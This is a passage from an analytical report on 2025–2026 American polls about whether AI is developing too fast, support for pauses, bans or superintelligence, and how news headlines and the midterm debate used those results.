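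If nobody's opinion changed in those three weeks, the published shares also suggest how unsure people answered when they had to choose. "Too fast" fell by 6 points, "about right" by 5 and "too slow" by 1, so about half of the unsure people had said "too fast" and most of the rest "about right". These are small differences between two samples, so the split is only a rough guide. Still, it is a reason to distrust the last column of the table, which assumes that unsure people would divide like everyone else, because they may well be more likely than others to choose the middle answer.

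The same uncertainty affects any comparison between Pew and AP-NORC. Without a "not sure" answer, Pew's share for "too fast" could have been anything from 63 percent, if no unsure respondents chose it, to 79 percent, if all of them did. AP-NORC's 64 percent is near the bottom of that range, so the two polls are consistent with either no real change between February and September or a considerable fall. A fall would be odd after a summer of increasingly loud warnings, so any gap between the polls more likely comes from differences in their questions than from a change in opinion.

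### Why the polls do not form one trend line

Even if the polls had offered identical answers, they would be hard to combine into a trend because they sampled different groups and worded their questions differently. Pew and AP-NORC reported on adults, YouGov sampled adult citizens, and Fox News surveys voters. YouGov called its early May question only "similar" to the one it asked three weeks later. The closest thing to a trend is YouGov's pair of polls from early June and late July, which appear to have offered the same answer options. The share answering "too fast" went from 65 to 63 percent, a change well within the margin of error, and both polls came before Amodei's essay.

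Eight percent chose "too slow" in AP-NORC's poll, compared with no more than 2 percent in Pew's and YouGov's. The difference could come from the panels, from the words "in the U.S.", or from real growth in the number of people who wanted AI to move faster. The lack of a "not sure" option in AP-NORC's poll doesn't explain it, because YouGov's early May poll apparently lacked one too.

The lowest figure came from a September survey of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom thought AI was moving too fast. Gold (2026) reported the result for the news site Semafor in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The survey was conducted for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so the sponsor might have been expected to want a higher figure. The result is 14 points below AP-NORC's, and surveying only registered voters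 can't explain the whole gap. If three quarters of adults are registered and half of those say "too fast", the figure for all adults would be under 63 percent even if every unregistered adult agreed. The answer options probably account for much of the rest, perhaps through a "not sure" option or a wider choice of answers.

AI also came last among the 13 issues those voters said they cared about. Many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may therefore hold that opinion quite weakly, and such opinions change most easily when a poll offers a new list of answers.

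Some questions about speed don't belong in the comparison. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51 percent of Americans thought AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38 percent about as fast and 8 percent not as fast. This question compares the pace with each person's own expectations, so someone who had expected very fast progress could answer "about as fast as expected" and still think it was much too fast.

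### "About right" and "full speed ahead"

AP-NORC's 27 percent for "about right" is almost the same as the Journal's 28 percent for full speed ahead, but the two groups aren't necessarily the same people. Someone who is comfortable with the current pace of AI may not want it to go faster. Amodei's complaint was that progress had been speeding up, so keeping the pace people liked in September might require some kind of restraint.

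Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told Ortutay and Sanders that "the speed doesn't really bother me". Opp also thought people would overuse AI and that it could make them lazy and weaken personal connections. Someone with those views could easily call the pace about right and then, given a choice between full speed and slowing down, choose slowing down.

People can also think AI is developing too fast without supporting a slowdown, and fear of China isn't the only reason. RealClearPolling described voters as thinking that AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Someone with that concern might want the government to move faster rather than AI to slow down. Others may think a slowdown is impossible. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the AP that he could do nothing to control AI and that it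 was "going to evolve". Someone who feels that way might see little point in supporting a slowdown. A person might also think chatbots are entering schools too quickly but want medical AI as soon as possible, and have to give one answer for both.

The two polls put a rough lower limit on one of these groups. In AP-NORC's poll, 35 percent thought the pace was about right or too slow. In the Journal's, 28 percent wanted full speed. If both results describe the same public and everyone in the Journal's poll picked a side, then even if every supporter of full speed came from that 35 percent, another 7 percent of adults had no complaint that AI was too fast and still wanted it slowed or stopped. Each supporter of full speed who thought AI was already too fast would add one more person to that group:

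content with the pace or wanting it faster, but for slowing or stopping = 7% + share who call AI too fast but want full speed

If 10 percent of adults thought AI was too fast and wanted full speed anyway, the other group would be 17 percent, about half of everyone who didn't think AI was too fast. Sampling error could account for much of the 7-point gap, and a "not sure" answer in the Journal's poll could account for all of it. A pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to measure either group properly.

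## Polls that offer a trade-off, a pause or a ban

AP-NORC did not give people reasons for choosing an answer. Four other polls from 2025 and 2026 included a reason or a condition in the question. In each of them a majority chose caution, ranging from 58 to 80 percent, and differences in the questions' wording probably explain much of that range.

### Slow and right, or quick with mistakes

The news site Axios and the Harris Poll run a yearly survey on companies' reputations, and in May 2025 they added a question about how companies should develop AI. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* gives the sample as 2,123 adults, and Axios (2025) reports that they answered online on May 8–10, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The slow option was to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The quick option was to get breakthroughs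 sooner but make mistakes along the way. Neither Axios nor AURN News printed the full question.

The question behind the 77 to 23 result gave each option a benefit and a drawback, but it favored the slow option by including a promise that going slowly works. Respondents who thought slow companies would make just as many mistakes had no way to say so. Most people would also rather have nearly any product right than early, so the 77 percent partly measures a general preference for quality. The slow option would probably have won by less if it had offered only later breakthroughs and a somewhat lower chance of mistakes.

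Axios found that 91 percent of baby boomers chose the slow option, compared with 77 percent of Generation X, 74 percent of Generation Z and 63 percent of millennials.

### Care at home or a lead over China

Fox News (2025) surveyed 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025, with a margin of error of 3 points. About three quarters spoke to an interviewer by telephone, and the rest followed a link in a text message. The question was what should be "the top priority for U.S. policy on artificial intelligence development", with two answers:

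- "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" (19 percent)
- "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" (80 percent)

Another 1 percent said they didn't know. Fox News varied the order of the two answers, but the question came last in the survey, just after questions about whether AI would increase income inequality and who should regulate it. Both may have made people think about risks.

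The mention of China gave people a reason to choose speed, the same reason Trump used in September 2026. It may not have added much support for speed, because the other answer didn't present losing the United States' lead as a consequence of being careful. A voter who wanted to beat China could choose care and assume that the country would stay ahead anyway, and "careful" is also an easy word to agree with.

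Napolitan News Service (2026) used the same argument about China, this time to describe the risk of strict rules. In an online survey of 1,000 registered voters on March 9–10, 2026, it asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead.

| Poll | Case for speed | Case for caution | Chose speed | Chose caution | Not sure |
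|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris | earlier breakthroughs, but mistakes | right the first time, but later breakthroughs | 23% | 77% | 0% |
| Fox News | a lead over China | attention to risks at home | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| Napolitan News Service | strict rules might let China lead | limited regulation is a risk | 33% | 43% | 23% |

Among people who picked a side, 81 percent chose caution in the Fox News poll and 57 percent in the Napolitan poll, so the "not sure" answers don't explain the difference between the last two rows. Naming a downside to caution probably accounts for some of that gap. The words "strict government regulations" may also account for some of it, since many people like caution but dislike government. Caution still led by 10 points in the Napolitan poll, which is more than chance would easily produce.

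The China argument may also have changed which groups favored speed. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to support forging ahead, although majorities in every group preferred care. In the Axios Harris poll, the oldest generation had been the most cautious. Older people also worry about AI in general. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 73 percent of likely voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Most likely, rivalry with China matters more to older voters, and "get it right the first time" appealed to them. This isn't certain, because the first two polls also reached people in different ways.

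Voters could choose care without wanting the government to slow AI down. When Fox News asked whom voters trusted most to regulate AI, 28 percent said the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, while 11 percent said AI should not be regulated. According to Balara, women and younger voters, who were more likely to choose care, leaned towards letting the industry monitor itself. Since 19 percent wanted rapid advancement but only 11 percent wanted no regulation, at least 7 percent, allowing for rounding, must have wanted both rapid advancement and regulation.

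### A pause until there are stronger rules

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults conducted from July 30 to August 4, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Verasight recruits some panelists at random, by address and text message, and others through targeted online ads or similar methods, so its panel falls between a probability panel and an opt-in one.

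The question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause". The pause would apply to developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, and would last "until stronger regulations are in place". The question then asked whether people supported or opposed the idea. 36 percent strongly favored it, 31 percent somewhat favored it, 11 percent somewhat opposed it and 5 percent strongly opposed it. The other 17 percent were not sure.

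Nearly everything in this wording favors a yes. In the question, experts propose the pause and none object. The pause is temporary and ends when a popular condition is met. It applies only to systems better than humans at most tasks, so people could support it without expecting to lose the chatbot they use at work. The question also omits possible downsides, such as delayed medicines or a Chinese lead. However, the visible "not sure" option let people without a view stay out of the 67 percent.

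The phrase about regulations makes the result hard to interpret. People who mainly wanted stronger rules, and had no strong feelings about a pause, would probably have said yes. So would people who wanted AI development to stop for good and saw a pause as a first step.

### Companies building superintelligence

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. Mousicos reported that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligence, and that 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it if companies built it. Searches did not find the firm's own report, so this report lacks the exact questions, their order, the share in favor and the margin of error. If the poll had a design effect like Annenberg's, the margin of error on the 58 percent would be about 4 points, which would still leave a majority opposed.

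The firm's definition of superintelligence listed scientific research, strategy and persuasion among the things it would do better than humans. People need some definition, because many have never heard the word. But people might fear strategy and persuasion in an opponent, and scientific research is the only hopeful item on the list. The word "companies" also matters, because someone who would accept a superintelligence built by a government or an international project could still oppose one built by companies.

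If the question about control came first, it may have raised opposition by making people think about losing control. If it came second, some people may have answered it in a way that justified the view they had just given. At least 19 percent of voters must have both opposed superintelligence and expected little control over it, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

The same firm had polled adults about advanced AI a year earlier for the Future of Life Institute. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes interviews with 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The institute's own summary reported that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if developed "without proper safeguards". Because of that condition, even someone who fully expects companies to install safeguards could agree.

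The 2026 poll covered only registered voters, as the Fox News one did, which probably shifts the results by a few points at most compared with polling all adults. In Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), for example, 63 percent of all adults and 66 percent of registered voters said AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, such as to develop weapons or blackmail users. Those figures imply a share of only about 46 percent among the 300 unregistered adults.

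### What happens when the wording changes

The best way to measure the effect of wording is to split a sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. Any gap larger than chance must then come from the wording. Searches found no experiment of this kind on slowing or pausing AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a paper on a repeated academic survey, mentions questions in reversed forms, such as supporting or opposing regulation that slows AI development. The researchers did not vary the wordings systematically because they were worried about the survey's length.

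The nearest thing to an experiment is the AI Policy Institute survey, which questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10–11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It offered the same ban alongside different alternatives:

| Proposed ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's | mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
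| Local data centers | data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centers | data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for banning more powerful AI fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards. Even if each pairing went to only half the sample, chance would explain a drop of no more than about 8 points. Consistent preferences could produce the drop, since a voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban in the first row and standards in the second. If both rows describe the same public, at least two thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

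This makes it hard to read Verasight's 67 percent as a preference for a pause over other policies. The institute's ban was quite similar to Verasight's pause, since it too was temporary, lasting until research proves the more powerful systems safe. Verasight offered no rival policy and implied that regulation was currently too weak, so its respondents probably faced much the same choice as voters choosing between a ban and no regulation. Support was close, at 67 percent for the pause and 63 percent for the ban. If Verasight had offered strong rules without a pause, most of the pause's supporters might have chosen the rules.

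The institute's wording favored its standards, though. It described them as preventing AI from escaping human control or being used to make biological weapons, while the case for no regulation put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The data-center guardrails included worker retraining, so some voters may have chosen them for the retraining and thought little about AI safety.

The institute also found that 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That is 24 points more than the share who opposed companies building superintelligence in the Bryson Gillette poll. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to attract agreement, which may explain part of the gap. The rest may come from voters who object to superintelligence only while nobody knows how to control it. Amodei argued for something close to that position, as did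 staff in their July statement, but respondents can't express it when the only choices are "support" and "oppose".

The effect of wording is hard to isolate when the questions come from different polls. In April 2023, for example, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults about a pause on certain AI research. YouGov had just found 58 to 61 percent in favor using three versions of the question, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities referred only to "some" leaders and added that others disagreed. It found 51 percent in favor and 25 percent opposed, and suggested that its more neutral wording explained the lower support.

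That may be right, but one of YouGov's versions also included the opposing case and still got 60 percent. Differences in who answered each poll could matter as much. Rethink Priorities found 70 percent in favor of a federal agency regulating AI the way it regulates medicines, while Monmouth University had found 55 percent three months earlier with a very similar question. Since those two polls differed by 15 points with nearly the same wording, a gap of 7 to 10 points is weak evidence that wording affected the results. Levels of support in 2023 are also a poor guide to opinion now.

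### Whether people have thought about it

Many people may have no settled view on AI policy and may make up an answer when polled. Rethink Priorities was concerned about collecting such "pseudo-opinions", and its own poll gave some grounds for this, since 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Three years later, Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* on a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, and probably not all of them had thought carefully about what "likely to go extinct" means.

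But a voter who ranks AI low may still firmly want it to slow down. They may care more about prices, or see no candidate who would do anything about AI. About 2 percent of voters must have both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. The rest of those who ranked it that high, around two thirds, thought extinction unlikely or had no view on it, and presumably cared about something more ordinary, such as jobs. The technology site Gizmodo described a survey in which AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the past year than any other.

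Caution won a majority in all four polls despite their very different wordings, and in Quinnipiac's September poll an even larger majority supported independent safety standards. This agreement is the usual reply to the objection, but the four wordings mostly favor caution, so it could come partly from a shared bias. The less favorable questions are a better test. Caution led by 43 to 33 percent when Napolitan News Service named China as a drawback, and by 51 to 25 percent when Rethink Priorities mentioned leaders who opposed the pause. Both leads are much smaller than 80 to 19 percent.

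The leads are also too large for weak opinions to explain easily. In the Napolitan poll, 23 percent were not sure. If the same share of Fox News respondents had no real opinion and all chose "careful" because it sounds pleasant, care would still have led by 57 to 19 percent without them. Its lead would disappear only if 61 percent of voters had no opinion and all chose care. In Verasight's poll, the pause would lose its lead only if 51 percent had no opinion and all chose the pause, in addition to the 17 percent who said they were not sure.

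Caution was more common among people who said they had strong views than among those with mild ones, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from people who had barely thought about AI. In the Verasight poll, 88 percent of the people with a strong view favored the pause, compared with 73 percent of those with a mild one. The AI Policy Institute's poll of voters shows the same pattern on a broader question. In that poll, 34 percent were mostly concerned about AI and 5 percent mostly excited, while the milder answers split more evenly, 22 percent to 13. This evidence is limited, because people can say they feel strongly without having thought much about AI.

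Other questions in Verasight's survey suggest that people are more certain of their worries about AI than of what to do about them. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* found that 85 percent were concerned and only 5 percent were unfamiliar with the topic. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69 percent were concerned and 5 percent were unfamiliar. More than three times that share had no view on the pause. The totals for concern are a little inflated because the scale offered three degrees of concern and only one answer for no concern. The shares who were very or extremely concerned were 58 and 41 percent, respectively.

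People also raise worries about AI without being prompted. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults saying in their own words how they felt about AI. The largest group, 33 percent, was concerned but had mixed feelings, and the most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. Only a few people mentioned that even AI's builders don't seem to feel in control of it. When the Institute for Family Studies invited remarks in a survey, it received dozens of negative comments, some of them furious, and very few positive ones. People who bother to write comments tend to have strong feelings, so they aren't typical. Still, the general unease seems real, while views on superintelligence may depend more on what the pollster has just told people.

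Heavy users of AI are somewhat less likely than other people to want more regulation, but a clear majority still do. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 71 percent of people who didn't use AI, 70 percent of light users and 63 percent of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate it. Heavy users had also been the least likely to say so in the winter, at 60 percent, so the difference is probably real. Frequent use doesn't show that someone has thought about AI policy, however.

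The overall share saying "too little" barely moved between the two surveys, from 65 to 68 percent. Settled opinions could explain this, but so could people answering almost at random, because their changes would cancel out. Only repeated interviews with the same people could show which explanation is right. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that opposition to data centers in people's own areas rose by 12 points to 61 percent over the same four months. Data centers have drawbacks that people can see, such as higher electricity bills. Support for a slowdown, which has no visible drawbacks yet, could change just as quickly if voters came to blame it for a delayed medicine or a Chinese lead.

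## How the Journal's result was reported and used

A dozen searches found no article, newsletter, company statement or speech that cited the Journal's poll, so it is unclear who used the figure in the debate up to early December, for what purpose, or how supporters of speed replied. The searches did not cover campaign groups' websites, where someone may well have cited it.

The one-sentence account of the result starts with the 28 percent figure and combines the answers for slowing and stopping. Its use of "Americans" for the respondents is accurate only if the Journal drew its sample from all adults. It includes no claim that anyone supported a particular law.

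### "Only 28 percent want full speed"

People are most likely to shorten the result to "only 28 percent of Americans want full speed." The word "only" implies that another answer did much better, which may not be true. If three restrictive answers shared the other 72 percent, they averaged 24 percent each, so full speed could have been the most popular single answer, and an editor who favored speed could truthfully have said so. The CBS News poll makes it unlikely that full speed came first, though its question was different.

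Here are some short versions that a newspaper or campaigner might use, with what would have to be true for each:

| Short version | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| 28 percent of Americans want full speed | The sample represented all adults, and the answer said something close to "full speed" |
| 72 percent want AI slowed or stopped | Nobody answered "not sure" or skipped the question |
| Most Americans want AI slowed down | More than half chose slowing, without counting those who chose a stop |
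| Most Americans want AI stopped, at least for now | The answers for a temporary and a permanent stop add up to more than half |
| Most Americans support a law to slow AI | The Journal also asked about a law, and more than half supported it |

The last version is the most tempting for campaigners but has the least evidence for it, because people can want AI to slow down without supporting a particular law.

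### Headlines about speed

Newspapers and websites covered the other autumn polls widely. How well their headlines matched the polls' numbers is a rough guide to how a result like the Journal's is probably reported.

Semafor ran its story on September 16 under a headline about the public wanting a say in AI development. Gold was reporting on a survey of registered voters, so "the public" was too broad. In its summary line, Semafor did refer to voters, and reported that half of them thought AI was moving too fast. That result doesn't show that they want a say in AI, since a person can hold either opinion without the other, but someone who saw only the headline and summary might take it as proof.

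Two days later, CBS News headlined its finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. None of the other autumn headlines discussed here distinguished slowing from stopping. But the CBS headline gave no number, so readers couldn't tell from it whether the majority was narrow or large.

The headline for the AP-NORC poll changed with each publisher. AP-NORC wrote that "most adults" thought AI was developing too fast, and the Associated Press changed this to "most Americans". Both are accurate for a sample of adults in which 64 percent gave that answer. Fortune then ran the same AP story as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), adding in the second half of the headline that 8 in 10 want AI kept under human control.

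The second half of Fortune's version probably understates the result, because it makes it sound as if 2 in 10 Americans didn't mind losing control of AI. The 8 in 10 were the people who called human control an "extremely" or "very" important goal for the government. Some of the others presumably thought it was somewhat important and would also want AI kept under control.

AP-NORC reported in its own summary that 8 in 10 respondents thought the government should "prioritize" both human control and the protection of workers. Prioritizing something normally means putting it ahead of something else, but respondents could rate every goal as highly as they liked.

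Just after giving the 64 percent figure, Ortutay and Sanders also wrote that AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, and that Trump had resisted one. This background is useful, but it could suggest that the 64 percent had sided with the company leaders. AP-NORC had asked respondents to judge the current pace, and its release includes no result on a slowdown. Letting regulation catch up was also only part of what the leaders wanted.

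On October 21, Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quoted two sentences from ABC News about a poll in which 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Readers could easily group its headline with the Journal's, although it had nothing to do with pace. The blog left out the sample and the margin of error but gave both percentages, so readers can see that about 1 percent gave no answer.

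The poll was probably Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026), which surveyed 2,545 adults from a probability panel on October 9–13. Its margin of error was 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 points for questions asked of only half the sample. A 57 percent result is a majority even with the larger margin of error, and "Americans" accurately describes a sample of adults.

Thinking AI is bad for society is different from wanting it to slow down. Forty-two percent of adults called AI good for society, but only 28 percent wanted full speed. If this poll and the Journal's describe the same public, at least 14 percent thought AI was good and still didn't choose full speed. The share is higher if some people who wanted full speed thought AI was bad.

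Political Wire also reported ABC's finding that about two-thirds opposed building new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. Fewer data centers would probably slow AI, so a campaigner could cite this as support for a slowdown, but many opponents may have been concerned only about their electricity bills.

### Headlines about the parties

Several headlines gave conflicting accounts of which party would benefit from the public's unease. Rothschild's (2026) Axios article of September 15, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, covered a New York Times/Siena poll. The article's first sentence made clear that the edge was small, and AI was the only good news for Republicans in that poll. "Edge" is a fair word for a small lead, but people who read only the headline would not learn how small it was.

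Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) followed two weeks later, with a headline that put the Democrats ahead on key issues. Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac polling analyst, said independent voters were siding with Democrats on AI, among other subjects. AP-NORC's late September interviews then showed the Democrats only 2 points ahead on AI.

Opinion may have shifted during September, when Amodei and Trump were arguing in public. The answers each poll offered could also account for the whole disagreement. In the AP-NORC poll, about 56 percent trusted neither party or both equally. If those people had been required to choose and had split 54 to 46 for the Republicans, the Democrats' 2-point lead would have become a Republican lead of about 2 points. A headline about which party leads on an issue is not worth much when more than half the public has no preferred party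 on it.

Other headlines stressed agreement between the parties. On September 16, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported on a poll by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, which found that Americans had become more concerned over the previous year about AI's effects on the environment. "Unified" seems a strong word for this. AP-NORC found later that month that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call minimizing AI's environmental harm an important goal for the government. Both results can be true, because people may share a worry and still disagree about whether the government should act on it.

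Ortutay and Sanders likewise described concern about AI's speed as bipartisan. That description is defensible, since about half or more of each party thought AI was developing too fast. But it omits the 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, which was more useful for judging how Congress might vote.

### Did the pace of AI affect votes on November 3?

Two headlines in the last fortnight of the campaign raised the possibility that AI would affect the election. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion piece for Time, wrote that most voters didn't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's best interests. The other headline, a week later, was on the Bryson Gillette poll. Both were predictions, and neither distrust of company leaders nor opposition to superintelligence shows that anyone would change their vote.

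Distrust might not even lead voters to favor a slowdown, since some may suspect that it would protect the biggest companies from competitors.

Quinnipiac's headline figure was that 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. This doesn't show that they would vote on that basis, and guardrails are a separate matter from pace. In the same poll, 39 percent backed Republicans for the House. The two shares add up to 110 percent, so if both questions went to the same voters, at least 10 percent of them preferred candidates who wanted stricter guardrails and also planned to vote Republican, even though a Republican president had just resisted a slowdown. Some of these voters may have had local Republican candidates who supported guardrails, and others probably cared more about something else.

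Three weeks before the election, very few voters considered the pace of AI the country's most important problem. On October 10–12, The Economist and YouGov asked 1,403 registered voters to name that problem in their own words, then sorted the replies into categories. Inflation came first with 22 percent, followed by presidential leadership with 14 percent and the economy with 12 percent. There was no category for AI, and only 2 percent of the replies were classed as "other". Some people who were worried about losing their jobs to AI may have been counted under the economy.

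Other polls from the same month suggest the same thing. NPR's *Voters want Congress to be a check on Trump* (2026), on a survey by Verasight and the newsletter Strength In Numbers, gave immigration and rising prices as examples of voters' top issues. In Marist Poll's *U.S. Midterm Elections, October 2026* (2026), 44 percent of likely voters said their vote was mainly against Trump, 21 percent said it was mainly for him, and 35 percent said he wasn't influencing it very much. Someone could oppose Trump partly because of AI, but that would be hard to separate from their other reasons.

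A Democratic lead can't be credited to AI either. Among likely voters, Democrats were ahead by 8 points in the Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos and Marist polls and by 12 in the poll NPR reported, and the president's unpopularity could explain a lead of that size without AI.

An issue that matters to few voters can still decide close races. In the survey for The Argument, 6 percent of registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. If a fifth of them had switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of it, 1.2 percent of all voters would have moved and the gap between the candidates would have changed by 2.4 points, too little to matter in most districts but enough to decide a close one. Control of the House looked like it might depend on close districts. In late October CBS News estimated that Democrats would win 229 seats, with a range of 215 to 237. They needed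 218 for a majority.

If AI swung any seats, data centers are a more likely cause than the speed of AI research. Ortutay and Sanders described them as prominent in major races, and voters can see one being built nearby and hold a local politician responsible. But a vote against a candidate who welcomed a data center would be weak evidence that the voter wanted AI to slow down.

All of this evidence comes from before the election, and the searches did not include exit polls or other coverage after November 3. An exit poll that listed AI among the issues would show how many voters cared about it. To find out whether it changed their votes, a pollster would need to have interviewed the same people before and after the summer's warnings, and asked them about the pace of AI separately from jobs and data centers.
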